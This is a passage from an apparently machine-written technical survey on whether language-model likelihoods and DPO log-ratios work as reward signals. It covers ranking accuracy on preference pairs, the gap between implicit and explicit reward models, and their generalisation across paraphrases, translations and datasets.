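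Among answers to the same prompt, the relationship mostly disappeared. Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 answers per prompt at a low temperature and computed a separate rank correlation for each prompt. The correlations were spread evenly around zero on five of the six benchmarks and had a positive mean only on MATH500. They tended to be higher on prompts that the model usually answered correctly, though with wide variation. As a result, in self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes a majority vote, weighting the votes by probability often did worse than counting them equally.

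These within-prompt results relate summed log-likelihood to correctness, which is narrower than reward. A right answer can be badly explained, and most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared per-token likelihood with human judgements on 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They formed ten pairs of responses for each prompt, and 25 people judged every pair. They also scored the responses by their perplexity under 56 language models. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood per token, so low perplexity means high average log-likelihood. They then correlated the difference between the two responses' scores with the average human preference. Taking the difference cancels any offset that depends only on the prompt.

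The correlations ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2-0.5B to 0.46 for Tulu 3 70B. If the differences followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the likelier response would be the preferred one in roughly 60 to 65% of pairs. Five of the six reward models had lower correlations, between 0.05 and 0.25, and the sixth, a Tulu reward model, reached 0.40. But when people rated single responses instead of comparing pairs, the Tulu reward model had the higher correlation, at 0.46 compared with 0.37 for the perplexity of Qwen3-32B.

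Likelihood agreed less with people's preferences when the choice was difficult. On the 60% of pairs that people judged most similar in quality, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.33 for Tulu 3 70B and from 0.38 to 0.15 for Qwen3-8B. It also fell where annotators disagreed most. Length may explain part of the overall result, since a longer response can have a higher average log-likelihood and people may prefer it for other reasons. Even so, this is the best evidence here that average log-likelihood carries some information about people's preferences between responses to the same prompt. It also shows that how well likelihood agrees with a reward model can be quite different from how well it agrees with people.

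The relationship is weak partly because a language model must predict how an answer begins as well as which answer is good. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) took single tokens as replies to one prompt and compared their log-probabilities under Google's Gemma models with their reward scores by eye. Tokens such as "The" and "A" ranked high on many of the probability lists. They can start many good answers, but they are poor answers by themselves.

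### Reward models and the style of particular language models

A response can be likely because almost any language model would predict it, or because it resembles the writing of one model in particular. Fein and colleagues tried to isolate the second case. They first computed each response's log-likelihood per byte under a language model m. They then subtracted the median of the same quantity across the other models in a panel of ten:

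relative likelihood under m = log-likelihood per byte under m − median log-likelihood per byte under the other nine

A positive value means that the response is more predictable under m than it typically is under the other models. Like the log-ratio, this value measures likelihood against a baseline, but the baseline is a group of unrelated models instead of the model the policy started from.

Fein and colleagues used 2,400 prompts from real chatbot users, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The 4,800 responses came from 24 language models. Fein and colleagues correlated the relative likelihoods with the scores of five reward models. The table gives the rank correlations for six of the ten language models.

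| Language model | AllenAI Llama 8B | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Qwen 0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |

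Most of the correlations are weak. Their average size across all ten language models was between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on the reward model. Squaring a rank correlation gives roughly the share of variation in reward ranks that is associated with relative likelihood, which is about 1% for the average correlation and about 14% for the largest, 0.37. The correlations remained statistically significant when Fein and colleagues divided by tokens or characters instead of bytes, used the mean instead of the median, or changed the panel.

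Fein and colleagues interpret the correlations as sensitivity to model style, possibly because reward models learn to favour the writing of the models that produced their training data. The numbers do not fit well with the simpler explanation that reward models favour the language model they were built from. All five reward models had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B, which is not the base of any of them. Skywork Qwen 8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with its base, Qwen3-8B, and Skywork Qwen 0.6B had a slightly negative correlation with its base, Qwen3-0.6B.

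The style interpretation is uncertain because the correlations pool all prompts. If Qwen2.5-7B is relatively good at predicting code and a reward model gives higher scores to answers to coding prompts, Qwen's relative likelihood would correlate with reward even without any preference for Qwen's style. Computing the correlations within each prompt would help separate these explanations. The correlations also don't show whether likely text has a high reward in general, because subtracting the panel's median removes most of the predictability that the models share.

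### From a correlation to a gain in reward

A within-prompt correlation does have a precise implication for what happens when a policy shifts towards its likelier responses. Suppose that we raise the probability of every response to a power α and rescale the results to add up to 1. An α of 1 leaves the policy unchanged, and a larger α favours the responses that were already likely. Zenn and Geiping show that, for any score f,

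rate of change of the average of f as α grows = covariance of f and log π(y | x)

where the average and the covariance are over responses from the sharpened distribution. Covariance has the same sign as correlation. If reward and summed log-likelihood are positively correlated among a policy's responses to a prompt, a small shift towards likelier responses raises the average reward.

The gain from sharpening may not last, because the covariance between log-likelihood and reward changes as the distribution does. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Log-likelihood and reward have a correlation of +0.61 under this policy, so sharpening it slightly raises the average reward above its initial value of about 1.06. Continued sharpening eventually puts nearly all the probability on B, the most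 likely response, and the average reward falls towards 1.

| α | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.06 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

At first the policy mainly moves away from A, the least likely and worst response. Later it also moves away from C, the best response, towards B, which is slightly more likely. The average reward ends up lower than it started, despite the positive correlation. A correlation measured on a policy's ordinary samples can therefore predict the effect of a small step towards more likely text, but not the effect of maximising likelihood.

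## Ranking tests on preference pairs

Preference pairs allow a simpler test than a correlation. Researchers take pairs labelled by people or a judge model, compute each response's log-likelihood under a language model, and measure how often the preferred response has the higher value. This rate is called ranking accuracy, and random guessing would give 50%. The test needs no reward model, and differences between prompts can't distort it because both responses answer the same prompt.

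The result depends on whether researchers use the summed or average log-likelihood. In the earlier example, the 200-token preferred response has the higher average but the lower sum, so the model ranks the pair correctly only by the average. Ranking accuracy differs from reward accuracy, which is computed from a reward model's scores or, for DPO, from the log-ratios.

### Results from 2024

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to 14 open models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. The models range in size from GPT-2 to 7 billion parameters and include models from before and after preference training. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the 14 models for each of the four datasets that consist of pairs.

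| Dataset | Source of the labels | By average log-likelihood | By summed log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test split | Crowdworkers | 49.5–52.9% | 45.5–46.7% |
| AlpacaFarm | Several human raters per pair | 49.8–55.6% | 39.1–42.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training split | Reddit votes | 56.3–60.3% | 35.1–35.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test split | Reddit votes | 40.6–45.3% | 23.1–24.8% |
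| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | Synthetic pairs | 56.6–95.1% | 65.9–79.6% |

With 1,000 pairs, sampling error alone can move a result by about 3 points either way. Ranking by average log-likelihood was therefore close to guessing on HH-RLHF and only slightly better on AlpacaFarm. Both accuracies are lower than the 60 to 65% that the correlations from Jiang and colleagues would imply.

The synthetic dataset is the exception. Thirteen of the 14 models scored above 80% on it by average log-likelihood, and even GPT-2 reached 81.5%. The preferred responses in that dataset must be more predictable than the rejected ones to almost any language model, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model can recognize quality.

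The other two datasets, UltraFeedback and StackExchange Preferences, can have more than two responses per prompt, and Chen and colleagues counted a prompt as correct only if the model ranked all of them correctly. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so random guessing would succeed 4.2% of the time on UltraFeedback. The models scored 2.1 to 3.5% by average log-likelihood and less than 2% by summed log-likelihood. These figures are much lower than those for the other datasets, but the task is also much harder.

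Preference training made little difference to the scores. On AlpacaFarm, the Zephyr 7B model scored 54.5% by average log-likelihood before DPO and 54.3% after it. Its score by summed log-likelihood went from 41.5% to 42.1%. The Tulu 2 7B model's scores changed by only 0.2 points on each measure.

### Why summed log-likelihood scores below half

Summing token log-probabilities penalises length, but people often prefer the longer response. Ten extra tokens with a log-probability of −1.0 each make a response about 22,000 times less probable, and small differences in quality per token can rarely make up for that.

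Ranking by summed log-likelihood is therefore close to choosing the shorter response. If the preferred response were longer in 58% of pairs, a rule that always chose the shorter one would score 42%, about what the models scored on AlpacaFarm. The narrow ranges in the table also suggest that the scores mostly reflect the lengths in the dataset. On HH-RLHF, all 14 models were within 1.2 points of each other by summed log-likelihood, although they differ greatly in size and training.

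Dividing by length removes this penalty, but Chen and colleagues point out that there is no known way to sample from a length-normalised likelihood. A model generates text according to its ordinary token probabilities, and the sum is the log of their product. The sum therefore shows which of the two exact texts the model is more likely to produce, but the average is a fairer test of whether likelihood can serve as a score.

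### The ranking that perfect training would reach

As the three-response example showed, even the optimal policy can give a better response a lower likelihood, because it starts from the reference model. A low ranking accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training failed. Chen and colleagues work out how much of the ranking error this starting point accounts for.

Let a be the share of raters who prefer response y₁ to y₂. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a = σ(r₁ − r₂), so the reward difference is log(a / (1 − a)). The formula for the optimal policy says that the gap in log-likelihood equals the reference model's gap plus the reward difference divided by beta. Taking exponentials gives

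π\*(y₁ | x) / π\*(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] × (a / (1 − a))^(1/β)

If 70% of raters prefer y₁ and beta is 0.1, the last factor is (0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, which adds 8.5 nats (natural-log units) to the log-likelihood gap. Perfect training would therefore correct the order if the reference model put y₁ less than 8.5 nats behind, but not if it put y₁ 20 nats behind. With a beta of 0.01, the same preference would add 85 nats.

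Chen and colleagues applied the formula to AlpacaFarm, where individual votes are available, and called the result the idealised ranking accuracy. They did not know every model's beta, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table compares the median idealised accuracy across those values with the accuracy each model achieved.

| Model | Average: observed | Average: idealised | Sum: observed | Sum: idealised |
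|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The observed accuracies are 19 to 59 points below the median idealised ones. Chen and colleagues call this difference the alignment gap.

The size of the gap is less certain than it appears from these numbers. When all the raters agreed, the calculation set the losing response's share of votes to 0.001, which at a beta of 0.1 adds 69 nats. But four raters will all prefer the same response 41% of the time even if only 80% of people prefer it, and an 80% share for the winning response would add 14 nats.

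Some of the idealised figures for the sum also seem inconsistent with the formula. Even at the least favourable beta, they were at least 90% for every model except Gemma. But at a beta of 10, a unanimous vote adds only 0.7 nats in the preferred response's favour. The models from which Zephyr, Tulu 2 and Llama 2 Chat started rank about 58% of these pairs wrongly by the sum, and the two responses' sums usually differ by much more than 0.7, so even perfect training at that beta seems unlikely to reach 90%. The averaged figures have another weakness, because the formula holds only for the sum.

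Still, there is good reason to think a large gap exists. Developers trained Zephyr and Tulu 2 with a beta of 0.1. At that setting, perfect training adds 11 nats to a response's log-likelihood margin over the alternative when voters prefer it three to one. It should therefore have corrected many of the closer pairs, but the actual training corrected almost none.

### Why DPO can lower its loss without correcting the order

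DPO's loss depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so the loss on a pair can fall long before the policy ranks the preferred response higher. In the earlier example, the reference model put the preferred response 87 nats behind. The log-ratios are +5 for the preferred response and −2 for the other. With a beta of 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.40, but the preferred response is still 80 nats behind.

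Chen and colleagues prove exactly how far the loss must fall. Let c be the reference model's log-likelihood for the rejected response minus that for the preferred one. The policy ranks the pair correctly by summed log-likelihood if and only if

DPO loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

In the example, c is 87 and the loss would have to fall to 0.00017. The pair's weight in the gradient also shrinks as the loss falls. Just before the order changed, that weight would be about 3,000 times smaller than at the start, so the pair would have almost no effect on training. If the reference model already ranks a pair correctly, c is negative and any reduction in the loss preserves the order.

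Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, three times each, and tracked how the models ranked the two responses in each of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when the model reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the corrections came much later, when the model was overfitting.

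Some of the uncorrected pairs are hardly errors in the ordinary sense. In one, a user thanks the assistant and says they will check a review site. The rejected response is "You're welcome." and the preferred response is a long paragraph on choosing a VPN service. The reference model's summed log-probability was 458 nats higher for the short reply. No sensible amount of training would make that exact paragraph more probable than the short reply, and it is not obvious that training should.

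### Average log-likelihood after DPO and SimPO

Meng and colleagues found that DPO, which does not target average log-likelihood, leaves the ranking of responses by that measure close to random. They trained a Mistral 7B model with DPO on UltraFeedback, then checked for each of roughly 60,000 training pairs whether the preferred response had the higher log-ratio and whether it had the higher average log-likelihood.

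| | Higher average log-likelihood | Lower average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Higher log-ratio | 23,000 | 21,200 |
| Lower log-ratio | 8,000 | 8,300 |

The log-ratio ranked 73% of the pairs correctly, and the average log-likelihood ranked 51% correctly. Whether one measure ranked a pair correctly was nearly unrelated to whether the other did. The average log-likelihood was right on 52% of the pairs that the log-ratio ranked correctly and on 49% of the rest. The policy had learned a good deal about the preferences in its training data, but its average log-likelihoods did not reflect this.

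*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of preference pairs for testing reward models, provides similar evidence. Ten DPO-trained models became clearly less accurate when they scored responses by the policy's likelihood alone, without the reference model.

SimPO trains the average log-likelihood directly, so its ranking accuracy and reward accuracy are the same. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Meng and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 71 to 74%, depending on the target margin between preferred and rejected responses in the loss. Average log-likelihood can therefore agree with preferences reasonably well on new pairs if it has been trained to. The agreement is much weaker in pretrained models and DPO-trained models.

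*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reports a similar advantage for SimPO with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models. On UltraFeedback pairs where both the prompts and the models that wrote the responses were new, DPO ranked 60 to 73% of pairs correctly and SimPO 76 to 93%. These pairs are easier to rank than most because they contrast the best response to a prompt with the worst. The comparison may also be uneven, because Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by the policy's likelihood but treat most methods' own training scores as equivalent to it. SimPO's score is not equivalent when the two responses differ in length.

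*RM-Bench* (2024) varies the style of responses separately from their correctness, so results on it suggest how much these scores depend on each. The table shows accuracy for models trained from the Llama 3 8B base model.

| Style of the preferred response | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the rejected one | 91.6% | 87.5% |
| Same | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Worse | 15.0% | 23.3% |

In pairs where the better-styled response was less correct, the DPO-trained model scored it higher 85% of the time. Accuracy on an ordinary preference dataset therefore depends heavily on how often the preferred response is also the more polished one.

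### A repeat from 2026

The figures from Chen and colleagues cover models released up to early 2024. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, Li (2026) ran the test on the somewhat newer Qwen2.5 family, using average log-likelihood and 5,120 pairs from RewardBench.

| Model size | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 67.2% |
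| 3 billion | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| 7 billion | 72.6% | 77.1% |

Each figure is uncertain by about 1.3 points. Accuracy rose with model size, and instruction tuning raised it more in the larger models. For the two smallest sizes, the difference between the base and tuned models is within the margin of error.

These scores are far higher than those of similarly sized models in 2024, but the datasets probably explain much of the difference. Li found high accuracy on pairs about code and lower accuracy on pairs about safety and refusals and on adversarial pairs, which are designed to mislead. HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm consist largely of open conversation, where size barely mattered. GPT-2 scored 49.9% on the HH-RLHF test split and Llama 2 7B 52.1%. Running both sets of models on the same pairs would show how much of the difference comes from the datasets. Qwen2.5 also dates from 2024, so none of these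 models belongs to the current generation.

Li warns against reading the scores as evidence that a model "prefers" good responses. A response can be more likely because of its wording, formatting or tokenization, without being more useful or correct.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Developers usually judge a trained model by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a person or a judge model prefers its response to another model's. In several experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together only at first, which suggests that a better ranking does not always produce better responses.

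Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO for one pass over the data. Ranking accuracy on training pairs rose from about 56% to 61%. The win rate against the reference model also rose at first, then declined while ranking accuracy was still improving. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the decline, because the loss on test data was still falling. However, the decline may be noise, since the win rate only varied between about 63% and 66%, and its standard error is about 2 points with 500 responses per measurement.

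Their other experiment produced larger changes. They multiplied the reference model's part of the DPO loss by a weight between 0 and 2. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a weight of 0 removes the reference model, so that the loss depends only on the policy's summed log-likelihoods. As they lowered the weight from 2 to 1.25, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. Below 1.25, ranking accuracy on the training pairs kept rising towards 90%, but the win rate fell. Ranking accuracy on test pairs stayed between about 54% and 60% throughout, which means that much of the improvement on the training pairs was memorisation.

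Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same pattern by varying beta. They trained Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 7B on UltraFeedback and measured ranking accuracy on the validation set using summed log-likelihood. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates adjusted for length.

| Beta | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu 2: ranking accuracy | Tulu 2: AlpacaEval 2 |
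|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 43.5% | 7.6% | 43.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 14.0% | 46.2% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 51.3% | 13.3% | 48.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 16.1% | 53.6% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 12.4% | 68.0% | Degenerate text |

Ranking accuracy rises each time beta is lowered, as the formula for the ideal ratio would predict, while the win rate peaks and then drops. At a beta of 0.005, the Tulu 2 model ranked 68% of held-out pairs correctly but could no longer write usable text.

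SimPO's margin has a similar effect. As Meng and colleagues increased it, held-out accuracy improved, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 16.8% without a margin to a peak above 21% and then fell.

Chen and colleagues suggest that pushing the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses too far apart damages the model's general writing ability from pretraining. The loss constrains only the difference between the two, so a policy can achieve a low loss even as both responses become less likely and probability moves to text that nobody has rated. This can't happen much while the policy is still close to the reference model, which would explain why ranking accuracy is a useful guide there but a poor one further away.

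### What fixed pairs can and cannot measure

These results raise the objection that the whole test may show little about what a model writes, since it only compares two fixed responses. Suppose that a policy spreads half its probability evenly over a million good long answers and gives 1% to a single bad short one. The bad answer is 20,000 times as probable as any particular good answer, so the policy ranks every such pair wrongly by summed log-likelihood. Yet when sampled, it produces a good answer 50 times as often as the bad one.

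*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) supports this objection experimentally. The study compared offline training, which uses a fixed set of pairs, with online training, in which the policy keeps generating new responses and a preference model labels them. A larger preference model stood in for human judgement. Offline policies classified 60 to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly. Online policies classified only about 50% or slightly less correctly, yet they generally produced better responses. Even among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. These experiments used the log-ratio rather than the likelihood to classify pairs, but the point about fixed pairs applies to both.

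The objection is convincing against using ranking accuracy to measure how good a model is, which Chen and colleagues explicitly do not recommend. It is much weaker against using ranking accuracy to test whether likelihood can serve as a reward. A reward has to score any response it receives, including ones the policy would rarely write, and SimPO's loss makes the same comparison as the ranking test on fixed pairs, so an accuracy near 50% is a real defect for this use.

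In the same online and offline experiments, even when the policies had written both responses in a pair, their log-ratios ranked them no better than chance at any point in training. An exactly optimal policy would rank these pairs correctly, so all of these policies were probably far from optimal. Likelihood itself seems to have a similar weakness, since Zenn and Geiping's within-prompt correlations were centred near zero on most benchmarks.

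## Held-out tests of the log-ratio as a reward model

DPO trains the log-ratio, which makes it the natural quantity for testing what a DPO-trained model has learned about preferences. The log-ratio multiplied by beta is the model's implicit reward. If this reward were as accurate on new pairs as an explicit reward model, developers could use the same model to write and judge responses.

### Scoring a new response

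Scoring a new response with the log-ratio takes one pass through the policy and one through the reference model, while an explicit reward model needs only one pass. With a beta of 0.1, the log-ratios of +5 and −2 in the earlier example become implicit rewards of 0.5 and −0.2.

A controlled comparison varies only the formula for the reward. Researchers train both kinds of reward from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss, then measure reward accuracy on held-out pairs.

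### Controlled comparisons from 2024

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, ran this comparison on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 93,000 pairs, with four random seeds for each model and the same order of pairs for both kinds of reward. The explicit reward models averaged 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% validation accuracy. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate at all three sizes, and the result held across the seeds.

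The validation pairs were unusually varied. They compared summaries from 241 different pairings of sources, while the training pairs covered only 47.

Huang and colleagues suspected three causes. The explicit model's loss applies only at the final token, while DPO's applies to every token. DPO's loss also contains beta. An explicit reward model can change a score a lot by adjusting its linear layer, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. With their beta of 0.05, two responses' log-ratios must differ by 40 nats for their rewards to differ by 2.

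Both methods in this comparison used the same learning rate, which may have suited one better than the other. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tuned the two methods separately. They trained three models on each of three preference datasets, then tested each resulting reward on new pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on pairs from five others.

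| Model | Training data | Same dataset: implicit | Same dataset: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Chatbot Arena | 74.6% | 75.3% | 59.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.2% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
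| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9% | 82.5% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.1% | 78.8% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7% | 81.6% | 66.4% | 69.2% |

On new pairs from the training dataset, the implicit and explicit reward models were equally accurate on average. On the other datasets, the explicit model was 1 to 5 points more accurate in every row of the results table. Across all their tests with shifted data, Lin and colleagues report that the implicit model was less accurate than the explicit one by 3 points on average and 7 points at worst.

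Moving to another dataset changes the prompts and the responses together, so Lin and colleagues also changed them one at a time. To test a change in prompts, they trained Gemma 2B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. To test a change in responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two Llama 3 8B models write new responses, which GPT-4 judged. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both tests.

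Accuracy on new responses matters because a policy's responses change during training. In iterative DPO, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO with Gemma 2B, starting from a DPO-trained policy with a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 10.1%. The win rate rose to 13.9% when the explicit reward model labelled the pairs, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

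### Is generating harder than judging?

One proposed explanation for the gap is that the implicit reward is harder to learn. Raising a response's implicit reward means raising its probability under the policy, so the model seems to need to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, while an explicit reward model only has to recognise them. In many tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

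Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that this explanation is wrong. They show that the implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one even if the total probability of the correct answers rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

A policy's log-ratios can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if the policy almost never produces a correct answer. One way to construct such a policy is to multiply the reference model's probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), where δ is the reward margin, and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the factor is about 2.7. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the policy produces one fewer than three times in a billion.

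Razin and colleagues also tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 pairs, each with a valid and an invalid route through a ten-point network. On 200 new pairs, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit one 98.0%. The DPO-trained model produced no valid routes when generating one for each network.

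So the difficulty of generating good responses doesn't explain the gap in reward accuracy. Razin and colleagues point out that it could still explain why policies trained with DPO sometimes write worse responses than policies trained with reinforcement learning.

### Dependence on exact wording

Razin and colleagues trace the gap to how a training step on one pair changes the reward of another response. They simplify the problem by holding the network's internal states fixed and training only the final layer.

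For an explicit reward model, the change in a new response's reward depends only on the internal states. The reward rises if the new response's state is more closely aligned with the preferred response's state than with the rejected one's. These states partly encode meaning, so a paraphrase of a preferred response should gain reward even if it shares no words with the original.

For the implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the responses contain. Every token of the new response interacts with every token of the training responses. For a preferred training response, the coefficient of each interaction is

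1 if the two tokens are the same, otherwise 0
− probability of the new token in the training token's context
− probability of the training token in the new token's context
+ overlap between the next-token distributions in the two contexts

The overlap is the sum, over the vocabulary, of the products of the two probabilities. Suppose the contexts are identical and the model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 0.4 each, with the rest spread thinly over many other words. The overlap is then about 0.32. If the preferred response contains "yes", the coefficients are as follows.

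| New token | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| "yes" | 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52 |
| "certainly" | 0 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = −0.48 |
| An unrelated, improbable word | 0 − 0 − 0.4 + 0.32 = −0.08 |

Training on "yes" reduces the reward for "certainly" about six times as much as the reward for an unrelated word. The probabilities of all words in a given position sum to one, so raising one lowers the others, and a synonym has more probability to lose. Training also lowers the probability of tokens in the rejected response, which can raise the reward of a paraphrase of that response.

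Razin and colleagues prove a stronger result for one-token responses, assuming that the internal states stay fixed and that both kinds of reward can fit the training data perfectly. For tokens that never appeared as responses in training, the implicit reward's accuracy is then exactly 50%. The final layer has separate weights for each token, and training never updates the weights for these tokens, so any two of them always have the same implicit reward. With enough training, the explicit reward model correctly ranks every new pair that a particular linear separator of the training states ranks correctly. How well it generalises therefore depends on how well the states separate good responses from bad ones.

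Real training updates the whole network and uses long responses, so Razin and colleagues also tested the idea with experiments. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was only about 2% accurate.

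At 2% accuracy, well below chance, the implicit reward was nearly always higher for disagreement. The choice of wordings may have exaggerated the effect, because half of the rejected training responses began with "My judgement" and both paraphrases of agreement began with "My response". A model that had learned to penalise "My" at the start would rank the paraphrases backwards. It would still be relying on surface wording, but ordinary paraphrases would rarely reverse its rankings so completely.

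### Results on chat, mathematics and code

Razin and colleagues then ran a more realistic comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback and, in a separate experiment, on 1,000 pairs from the mathematics dataset RewardMATH. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses and translate them into French and Spanish. The table gives the average accuracy on each test set of 200 pairs.

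| Test pairs | Chat training: explicit | Chat training: implicit | Maths training: explicit | Maths training: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
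| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The models trained on mathematics provide the clearest support for the wording explanation. Both kinds of reward were about 97% accurate on new RewardMATH pairs. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which have a different form, the explicit reward model scored 98.8% and the implicit reward fell to near chance.

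The chat results fit less well. The explicit reward model led by 10.6 points on the original responses and by 10.8 on the paraphrases, so rewording barely changed the gap. Its lead was only 3 to 5 points on the translations, which replace almost every word. Razin and colleagues argue that the original test responses already differ from the training responses mainly in wording, which would explain the large gap on them. But the implicit reward still ranked about 61% of the translated pairs correctly, so it must have learned something beyond the exact tokens, which the theorem about single-token responses doesn't allow for.

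The gap on the original UltraFeedback pairs is also much larger than the 0 to 3 points that Lin and colleagues measured on that dataset. Training set size could explain the difference, because they trained on roughly 100,000 samples and a larger training set covers more of the wording in new responses.

When the subject changed between training and testing, the implicit reward often did as well or better. After training on chat, it was 22 points ahead on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and 8 points ahead on code. After training on mathematics, it was 14 points ahead on code. Razin and colleagues leave the cause open. Lin and colleagues found mixed results with Gemma 2B on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and code. The implicit reward led by 12 points after training on Chatbot Arena but trailed by 11 after training on UltraFeedback.

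Razin and colleagues also tested some of the other suspected causes. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they gave an explicit reward model the average of the internal states at all the response's tokens, and they removed the reference model from the implicit reward. Neither change altered the overall pattern, and neither did varying beta between 0.005 and 0.1. These results count against two of the causes Huang and colleagues suspected, the use of every token and the presence of beta. They also suggest that subtracting the reference likelihood is not the main problem.

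A third type of reward model helps narrow down the cause. Its reward is the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when given a prompt and a response and asked whether the response is good. This reward is also a likelihood, but of the verdict rather than the response. This reward model scored 71.4% on the UltraFeedback test pairs and averaged 66.6% on the reworded and translated ones, close to the explicit reward model.

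Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the reward differences. After Razin and colleagues adjusted for scale, the average reward difference between two responses to an UltraFeedback prompt was 1.01 for the explicit reward model and 0.81 for the implicit one. Larger differences can make reinforcement learning easier, because a policy gets little guidance when all its responses receive similar rewards.

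### Comparing models trained on different data

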